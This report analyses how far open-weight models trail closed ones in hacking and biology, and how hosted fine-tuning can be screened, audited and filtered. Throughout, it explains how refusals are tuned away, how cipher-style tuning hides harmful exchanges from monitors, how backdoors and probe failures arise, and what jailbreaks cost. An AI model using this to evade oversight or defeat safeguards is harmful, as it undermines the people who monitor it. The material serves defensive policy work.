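AISI's July study warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but by December one open-weight model had reached a similar level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newest Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, which have stronger defences than The Last Ones. It did so even though Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

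In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts to attack a network called Doing Life, and Mythos 5 completed two. Doing Life has antivirus software on every machine and takes 23 steps to attack from inside. In a harder version, where the attacker starts outside with no password, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. A successful Kimi run cost about $42. On the hardest network, Zero Energy, neither model succeeded in any of 12 attempts.

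Faisal puts the lag behind Mythos 5 at about four and a half months, and AISI concludes that its July estimate has broadly held. With so few attempts, AISI cannot rule out modest differences between the two models. The networks also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did not test exploit development in this round, so the December result doesn't establish that Kimi K3's successor has caught up in the skill where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind.

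### Why the figures disagree

The estimates differ partly because the analysts start counting from different dates. AISI counts from one model's release to another's, whereas Lee and Barry counted back from October, about two months after Zhipu launched GLM-5.3. Counting from the August launch would reduce their six to seven months to roughly four to five, which is within AISI's range. Their longer figure is also valid, because it measures the lag for an attacker in October, who would still have been using GLM-5.3.

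The choice of test makes a larger difference. On CyberGym, a test of finding real software flaws, GLM-5.3 had no lag, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, according to the trade-press article *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. Its reported score on ExploitBench was 54.4%, more than double that of GLM-5.2 but well below the 76.2% that the best American models had averaged in July.

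Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, take the middle position that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview was five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in warning about it, but their estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain why open-weight models trail further on exploits than on general tests. The Decoder, a news site, points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about hacking, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would have few such examples to learn from. That would explain how Kimi K3 could be near the frontier in general but far from it on ExploitBench. This remains a hypothesis because the test results alone cannot establish how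 Moonshot trained the model.

The longer lag on longer tasks may have a similar cause, or small weaknesses may add up over many steps. Specialised tests in areas other than hacking can also show a longer lag than the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's measurements, includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly on which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

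AISI also says its setup probably underestimates the open-weight models' maximum ability slightly, because it did not look for special prompts or other improvements. An attacker with the weights would have good reason to look for them, and could fine-tune the model as well.

### How a short lag can hide a large difference

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the closed models improved during it. In Raschka's figures, Ergo is 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro and scores 14 points lower. Kimi reached its level 93 days after Fable 5.1 did and is 31 points below the current frontier. The 93-day gap is only slightly longer than the 84-day gap but covers more than twice as many points.

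In a long attack, a small difference in skill also grows at every step. Suppose that an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and a model completes each with probability $r$. The chance of finishing is then

$$P = r^{32}$$

If $r$ is 0.93, the model finishes about one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones. If $r$ is 0.984, it finishes about six times in ten, as one of the two most reliable closed models did. On a test of single steps, the two models would look very similar, at 93% and 98%. The steps of a real attack vary more in difficulty. TechInformed notes that the later steps of The Last Ones take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model is more likely to fail near the end. But a test of short tasks would still understate the difference between the two models on a full attack.

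The last row of the earlier worked example assumed, by coincidence, the same sixfold difference for harm. Success on a simulated network is not the same as harm in the world, but the size of the assumed difference wasn't far-fetched for a lag of a few months.

Models sometimes gain abilities abruptly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that no model had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs, and that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten soon afterwards. By July, closed models were completing it in most of their runs. There was a similar jump on Zero Energy, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it in AISI's tests with safeguards off, while the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

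Kimi K3.1 Pro, which failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network, may therefore be only months behind a model that always succeeds. No one can yet calculate its lag on that network because no open-weight model has solved it. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, and it sees the time until then as a period for defenders to prepare.

These comparisons also leave out what open-weight models can already do. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. That may well be enough for someone who wants to break into unpatched browsers, and a higher-scoring closed model would add little.

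### Biology and the models that customers can tune

None of these measurements gives a lag for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, and the difference between the general and hacking lags shows why. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of a maliciously tuned gpt-oss with o3 included biology, but it compared the models' scores without calculating a lag in months. A developer would need a separate measurement to estimate $H_o$ for pathogen design, preferably one based on long practical tasks as well as exam questions.

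Almost all the figures also compare open-weight models with the best closed models, whether or not customers can fine-tune them. For hosted fine-tuning, the closed model in the comparison should be one that a customer can tune. The most capable models on the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 list of tunable closed models were OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's index allows a rough comparison with what was then available elsewhere:

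| Model | Status in December 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | closed, near the frontier | 153.7 |
| o4-mini | closed, tunable | 146.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed, tunable | 146.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | 146.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed, tunable | 137.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven points behind GPT-5.2 but practically level with the two best closed models that could be tuned. Four months later, Kimi K2.6 was almost five points ahead of those two. An attacker therefore gave up little or no general ability by tuning an open-weight model, even though the best closed models were still months ahead. The comparison doesn't measure hacking or biology skills separately, and it would change as soon as a developer let customers tune its newest model.

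The lag also depends on the attacker's hardware, because the open-weight models in these comparisons are often far too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. Fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, so someone who uses only their own machine may be even further behind. Anyone willing to rent computers can tune the larger models and avoid most of that extra lag.

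## What fine-tuning adds to open and closed models

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by removing its refusals or by raising its skill. Removing refusals lets users draw on the abilities a model already has but adds no new ones. Only added skill can make an open-weight model more capable than it was at release, and so narrow its gap with closed models. In the experiments so far, refusals were cheap to remove, but skill was much harder to add unless a developer spent heavily on further training.

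### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they assume an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist training data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker, training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

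The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then tried to raise its skill in biology and hacking.

For biology, they trained the model to work through specialist problems while searching the web. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, which represented what an attacker would have after getting past o3's refusals.

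| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: practical know-how, multiple choice | one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response: written answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | lower | no clear difference from any of the three |
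| TroubleshootingBench: errors in protocols that are not online | lower | clearly higher |

On the Gryphon test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the tuned model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. Most of that gain came from removing refusals. On ProtocolQA, the tuned model still scored below human experts, even though the researchers had made training data to address that weakness. They attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Attackers can connect a browser to a model without changing its weights, though OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to use one better.

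OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and advanced biology. On average, the tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, so OpenAI's summary that the tuned model remained below o3 fits its internal biology tests better than these. The tuned model scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late to be included.

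Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which contestants break into a vulnerable program to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

The researchers gave several explanations. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in their tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, because the tuned model did not try to use it in 74% of cases. Most failures had little to do with hacking knowledge and came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches. The model had already been trained extensively in the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes.

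Other ways of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI did not tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. As a result, gpt-oss's lead over them looks too large, and an attacker's best open alternative in 2025 may have been better than any model in the study. A better-prepared attacker might also have achieved more than the researchers did, because they used simple tools and a fairly small set of training data with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

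### What heavier training can add

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar but narrower exercise. The company, which publishes open-weight models and runs a fine-tuning service, trained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tuned versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Because this training aimed at compliance, the result is weak evidence about how much skill an attacker could add.

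Further training can make a model much more capable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's internal test of exploit development, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained without filtering out hacking data solved 90.5%.

Training may have helped Kimi a lot and gpt-oss only a little because Moonshot trained its model on a far broader range of work, whereas OpenAI's researchers concentrated on a few hundred hacking puzzles. If a model fails mainly because it plans badly and misuses its tools, broad training should help more than extra puzzles. The improvement in general skill need not be large. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored only about five points higher than K3 (61.2% against 55.95%).

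An outside attacker would struggle to copy this, because Moonshot had built the original model and had a large collection of training tasks and the systems to run them. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot did not say in its announcement how much computing the training took. The Kimi result is therefore better evidence of how much a released model can be improved than of what a typical attacker would achieve.

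### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill by filtering the relevant material out of its training data. If the filtering works well, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the skill in the model, where later fine-tuning can uncover it.

Maier recounts that Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as training continued. The company traced the rise to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

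Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it liked. Constantin adds scores for two other open-weight models:

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
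| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered and released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

The filtered model kept about five sixths of the gain over K3. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test has only 21 tasks. If so, the unfiltered model solved 19 and the filtered one 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter's true effect may be somewhat larger or smaller than the reported scores suggest, but the filtered model was clearly still capable.

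Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the skill that Moonshot removed. An attacker may have little reason to try, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was already better at the same tasks, according to Moonshot's own figures.

Evidence on filtering biology data is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the weight of several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, its researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models did about equally well in biology. This suggests an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology, though the researchers acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents could help.

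More thorough filtering has worked better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites experiments that greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one experiment, the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Across the studies the paper reviews, filtering gave the most durable protection when developers removed material on a whole field of science. It did not give lasting protection when they filtered for narrower topics or for tendencies such as toxicity.

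Thinking Machines suggests that biology may suit this approach because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, such as conditions and reagents, which a model has to read somewhere. Hacking probably depends more on reasoning about code, which would help explain why Moonshot's model lost so little. But even in biology, a capable model might work out some of what it has not read, or look it up with a browser.

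Filtering could protect a closed model better than an open one. A customer who wants to restore the missing knowledge through hosted fine-tuning has to upload it in the training file, where the provider can look for it.

### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build models that are hard to retrain for harm. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why these defences erode under continued training, defines the attacker's aim with two measures. Harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, is low when the model fits answers that fulfil harmful requests. Capability loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is low when it does well on tests of general ability. The attacker wants weights $\theta$ such that

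$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) \le a \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) \le b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the highest losses at which the model is still useful for the attack. A defence can work by keeping harmful loss high during tuning, or by making the model lose its general ability as harmful loss falls. In the second case the attacker would get a model that complies but writes nonsense.

With open weights, the attacker chooses the data, the training objective, the size of each update and the number of updates. If a defence holds for a hundred steps, the attacker can run a thousand or start again with different settings. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* therefore concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous".

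How much a defence hinders attackers depends on what fine-tuning would cost without it. Suppose removing a model's refusals costs $20 and a defence multiplies the necessary training by a hundred. The attacker then pays $2,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group. Attackers who have the weights may not need to train the model at all. Thinking Machines cites research showing that refusals can depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity, which these attackers can remove directly.

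In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can control many of the choices that defeat these defences. It can limit training steps, fix the size of the updates, or mix safety examples into the customer's data. *A Few Steps Further* reports that researchers developed some of these defences for such services. A defence that fails after a thousand steps could still be useful to a provider that allows only two hundred, as long as the customer cannot run several jobs in a row.

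### The cost of tuning a very large model

Someone who only wants an open-weight model without refusals may be able to download one for free. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have tuned thousands of text models to remove refusals. Hackers may not even need a tuned model, since AISI saw no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro in simulated attacks.

Adding skill to the largest models is more expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base. The memory needed for training gives a rough idea of the cost. Common methods of updating all the weights take about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to hold the weights, the planned changes and a running record of earlier changes. That comes to

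$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bytes} \approx 45 \text{ terabytes}$$

or about 240 graphics processors with 192 gigabytes each. If each processor rents for $4 an hour, the group costs about $23,000 a day, and a million dollars pays for roughly six weeks. The attacker in OpenAI's study could therefore afford to retrain all of Kimi's weights, though not for long.

A cheaper method leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Storing the model at two bytes per parameter takes 5.6 terabytes, so about 40 of the same processors would be enough, with some room for working memory. Using them for a week at the same price would cost about $27,000.

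These estimates leave out the cost of failed runs, data preparation, and the practice environments that reinforcement learning requires, in which the model has to attempt each task many times. For an attacker trying to raise a model's skill, these could easily cost more than the memory.

Expertise is probably a greater obstacle than money. OpenAI's researchers noted that assembling some of their biology data took more knowledge than a novice would have. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that deploying an open model as capable as Mythos requires the weights, a harness (the software that gives the model effective tools), and enough computing power to run it.

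Moonshot has made part of this easier. It released K3's weights with software for running the model efficiently and operating AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The software helps legitimate users, but attackers can use it too.

Rented training services can remove more of the technical work. Tinker, the hosted fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, lets customers bring their own data and write their own training procedure. The company considers such services riskier than ordinary API access but less risky than publishing weights, because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off.

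An attacker who uses a hosted fine-tuning service to tune an open-weight model gives up some of the privacy that made open weights attractive. Renting bare machines avoids most of the provider's oversight but requires the skills to run a large training job. State hackers and well-funded criminal groups could probably manage it, but a lone novice would more likely depend on models that others had tuned.

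### Comparing the attacker's three options

An attacker can tune an open-weight model, use a closed model as its developer offers it, or tune a closed model through a hosted service.

| Option | Refusals | External safeguards | Skill available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned open-weight model | removed | none | the open-weight model's skill, plus whatever tuning adds |
| Untuned closed model | in place | in place | the closed model's skill, minus whatever the safeguards block |
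| Tuned closed model | weakened or removed | in place if the host applies them | the skill of a closed model that customers can tune, plus whatever tuning adds |

Let $O$ and $C$ be the scores of the open and closed models on some test with their refusals out of the way, and let $d_O$ and $d_C$ be the points that skill training adds to each. If the attacker can tune both, the remaining gap is

$$G = (C + d_C) - (O + d_O)$$

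Suppose the closed model leads by 12 points and fine-tuning adds 5 points to each model. The tuned open-weight model is then 7 points behind the untuned closed model, but still 12 behind the tuned one. Evidence that fine-tuning improves open-weight models therefore does not prove that hosted fine-tuning has become harmless. Fine-tuning narrows the gap only if open-weight models gain more from it than closed ones, for instance because an attacker can train them for longer.

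OpenAI's biology experiment with o4-mini comes closest to a direct comparison of a tuned open-weight model with a tuned closed one. o4-mini, which customers could tune at the end of 2025, did about as well as gpt-oss once both had lost their refusals, so an attacker interested in biology would have gained little skill at that time by tuning o4-mini instead. However, OpenAI removed o4-mini's refusals internally and did not try to maximize its skill, so the experiment does not measure $d_C$.

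For hacking, the closed models had a clearer advantage in 2025, but attackers hardly needed to tune them. The public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of OpenAI's hacking tasks and outscored every version of gpt-oss. An attacker would have done better with untuned o3 than with an open-weight model after expensive training.

Open-weight models have since become extremely useful for several kinds of hacking, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It cites an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks. Developers of closed models have put more of their protection into external classifiers. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found closed models far ahead with those classifiers switched off. But NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is less certain than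 its estimates for other models, because it comes from a single test.

Training away a closed model's refusals makes little difference to requests that the classifiers reliably block. But if refusals were the main obstacle, as they were on the Gryphon biology test, tuning could give an attacker nearly all of the closed model's skill.

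## What a hosting developer can monitor and withdraw

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can check the customer, the training data, the tuned model and every later request, and can cut off access at any of these points. In published tests, the best filters on live requests have been hard to bypass, while checks on training jobs have missed many attacks. However, most tests of the request filters used untuned models, and attackers who lose access keep the answers they already have.

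### The customer and the training file

Before training starts, the provider knows which account requested it and how the customer pays. This is weak evidence of identity, since people can open accounts under false names or use stolen ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes stricter vetting for customers who want to use its models without certain filters. Staff manually check whether the organisation is legitimate, complies with Anthropic's policies and keeps its systems secure. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, because a thief with the right key could pass as a vetted customer. A provider could apply the same vetting to customers who want to fine-tune a strong model.

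A customer may also build a product on the model and serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends but does not require that such customers attach a stable code identifying the end user to each request, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole product. OpenAI warns that these blocks work only if the customer stops blocked users from opening new accounts.

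The training file gives the provider more information. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among its most advanced tunable models, lists four kinds of content that the company screens for: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Like OpenAI's tests of tuned models, Microsoft's screening has no category devoted to weapons or hacking.

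Reinforcement fine-tuning reveals more about a customer's aims than supervised fine-tuning does. OpenAI runs the customer's grader itself, so it can inspect both the model's answers and the rule that rewards them. A grader that gives its highest scores for complying with dangerous requests would be strong evidence of harmful intent.

Screening also blocks honest customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked for help on Microsoft's support forum after a fine-tuning job failed because the data contained violence. The customer was building a classifier and needed those examples. Microsoft had already let the organisation adjust the filters on its deployed models, but it still screened the training data.

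Researchers have got harmful training past providers' screening, so a host also needs to examine the model that comes out.

### Testing the tuned model

Microsoft tests a tuned model by simulating conversations with it and measuring how often it produces the same four kinds of harmful content. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft says the service logs only the verdict and does not store the training data for these evaluations. This helps protect customers' privacy but presumably leaves less evidence for any later investigation.

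Whether a tuned model passes a safety test can depend partly on chance. When Fraser and colleagues tuned the same small open-weight model on the same harmless data with different random seeds, the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case. Scores also varied when they tested one unchanged model five times. A host with a fixed threshold would therefore do better to repeat the test when a score falls near it.

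In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer whose model planned data analyses reported that a dataset that had once passed the safety evaluations was now failing them with the same seed and settings. A respondent said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this but did not explain the cause.

A fixed set of questions also works poorly against an attacker who expects the test. Egler and colleagues therefore let their auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, read or summarise the training data, question the model before and after tuning, run a standard safety test, and adapt that test to anything suspicious it found. The agent then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

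The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious and five harmless models, all of which they had made through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The malicious models had evaded the existing defences. They audited each model twenty times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits of malicious models that the agent flagged, at three false-alarm rates.

| Tools available to the auditor | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
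|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models, adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test did badly because most of these models behaved well until someone questioned them in the way the attacker intended. The agent could learn what to try by reading the training data. The full set of tools caught the most attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, but did much worse when the researchers allowed no false alarms. In a separate trial, an eleventh audit reviewed the findings of ten others. When the audits could only read the training data and question both models, this method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

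These rates are rough because the false alarms come from only 100 audits of five harmless models, so each audit counts for 1 percentage point. Some of the alarms were reasonable. One harmless dataset, in a language with few online texts, had made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests. The agent detected this real change but misjudged the customer's intent. The 56.2% detection rate applies only to attacks that had already got past simpler checks, so a host using both the agent and those checks would catch a larger share of all attacks.

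Even a 1% false-alarm rate causes trouble when malicious jobs are rare. If a share $\pi$ of jobs is malicious, the auditor flags a share $d$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the chance that a flagged job is malicious is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose ten jobs in 10,000 are malicious. With $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, the auditor flags about six of the ten, along with about a hundred harmless jobs, so only about one flagged job in nineteen is malicious. The host could use the flags to decide which jobs to examine more closely, but if it banned every flagged customer, most of those banned would be honest.

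### Looking for an attack in the weights

A host has the weights from before and after tuning, so it can also examine what changed. This could help it find backdoors, which are harmful behaviours triggered only by a secret phrase, such as the "magic words" used by Qi and colleagues. The weights must contain whatever produces the behaviour, even if no tester knows the phrase.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on a very small open-weight model with 270 million parameters. A script summarised the change in weights on one page, listing the words the change affected most. A language model then compared the page with a short description of what the tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

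With this method, the language model flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that make tuning cheaper. When Bulut instead gave it a comparison of what the two models were likely to write on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48. A host can run the models it trains, so it has little reason to rely on weights alone.

A different detector did much better on adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to twenty statistics and trained a simple classifier to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. It made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three models with two to three billion parameters each. It probably did better largely because it learned from labelled examples, which Bulut's method did not use. However, a real attacker's adapter may not resemble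 those examples.

A host would need to adapt Bulut's method in one other way before using it. In the experiment, the team that ordered the tuning described its purpose, and the description was always true. When the description permitted the suspicious change, the language model flagged it in only 1 of 47 cases. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer would write the description, and a malicious customer would lie about the purpose.

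### Why an external filter survives fine-tuning

Once the tuned model is in service, the host can still inspect every request and answer. An external filter is a separate program with its own weights, $\varphi$. It gives a score to each exchange of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and blocks the exchange if

$$C_\varphi(x, y) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the host sets. Fine-tuning can undo refusals because it changes the model's own weights, $\theta$, but it cannot change $\varphi$ or $\tau$. The filter therefore works exactly as before, though it may now have to judge answers unlike any that its developer trained it on.

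Some newer safeguards are only partly external. A probe is a small classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway while writing an answer. It estimates the chance of harm as

$$p = \sigma\big(W^\top \psi_\theta(x, y) + b\big)$$

where $\psi_\theta$ is the internal activity, $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and the host has fixed $W$ and $b$ in advance. Fine-tuning leaves $W$ and $b$ alone but changes $\psi_\theta$, so a probe that worked on the original model may fail on a tuned one.

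This could affect the system that Anthropic researchers describe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In the design they recommend for production, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an external classifier. The final score then gives slightly more weight to the probe than to the classifier. If tuning lowered the probe's scores on harmful exchanges, many would never reach the external classifier. A host could retrain the probe for tuned models or send all their traffic to external classifiers. The earlier version, which used two external classifiers and no probe, cost about eight times as much to run.

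Probes seem to stay accurate after a model undergoes ordinary training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that, in four model families, probes trained on a base model had similar accuracy on two of its successors, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained on a stronger model's outputs. Neither successor was trained to defeat the probes.

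*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) compared four kinds of monitor on maliciously tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B that concealed harmful exchanges. It also tested models tuned for harmless purposes, using both ordinary and openly harmful prompts. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across seven test sets of each kind.

| Monitor | Concealed harmful requests | Harmlessly tuned models |
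|---|---|---|
| Standard content filter | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate language model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The tuned model checking itself | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The content filter ran outside the tuned model, so tuning did not affect it, but it missed almost every concealed request. The separate language model did better but was unreliable on some test sets. Self-checking did surprisingly well, but a host should not rely on it, because an attacker can choose training data that makes the model worse at checking itself. The probe did best, partly because the researchers had trained it on many tuned models, including malicious ones. They describe its false alarm rate as low to moderate and did not test it against attackers trying to evade it.

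### How well live filters resist attack

The best evidence on external filters comes from Anthropic, which trains classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its May 2025 report describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed less than 33.

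Even a method that worked on seven questions took at least three more hours of effort to answer the eighth. On most questions, the successful answers were also less detailed than those of a model without safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this is partly because participants moved on once they had a passing score. It also notes that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller than the ones tested and might be less robust.

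Cunningham and colleagues later tested several newer designs the same way, with paid testers and eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 |
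| One classifier that judges each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one screening for the other | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe and external classifier | 198,000 | 1 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial from December 2025 to January 2026. Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the designs precisely. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, and at the third system's rate, one or two. Experts outside the paid programme found universal methods against the third system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

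Other companies' filters can be much weaker. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the AI safety testing non-profit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a reusable attack on each of four leading models by running several hundred thousand prompts against them. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to find, and one on Grok 4.5 cost $58. FAR.AI cautions that these figures assume a low-effort attacker and that an expert could find more attacks.

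The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AISI similarly found that the expert effort needed to get past safeguards for certain kinds of request differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. An estimate of $q$, the share of attackers who get through a host's checks, therefore cannot be carried over from one host to another. AISI did find weaknesses in every system it had tested.

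These attackers could change only their prompts. A customer who tunes the model can also weaken its refusals, and might teach it to produce answers the filters miss. Prompts that disguise a harmful exchange also tend to make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to Claude Opus 4, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who can train the model might avoid some of that loss.

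Losing refusals alone may not ruin Anthropic's system. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which the strength of the classifiers was the main influence on how well the whole system resisted attack. But the published tests do not include a maliciously tuned Claude behind those classifiers. Anthropic says that fine-tuning access may make safeguards harder to enforce, and promises to review its threat models and defences before offering any significantly new form of access.

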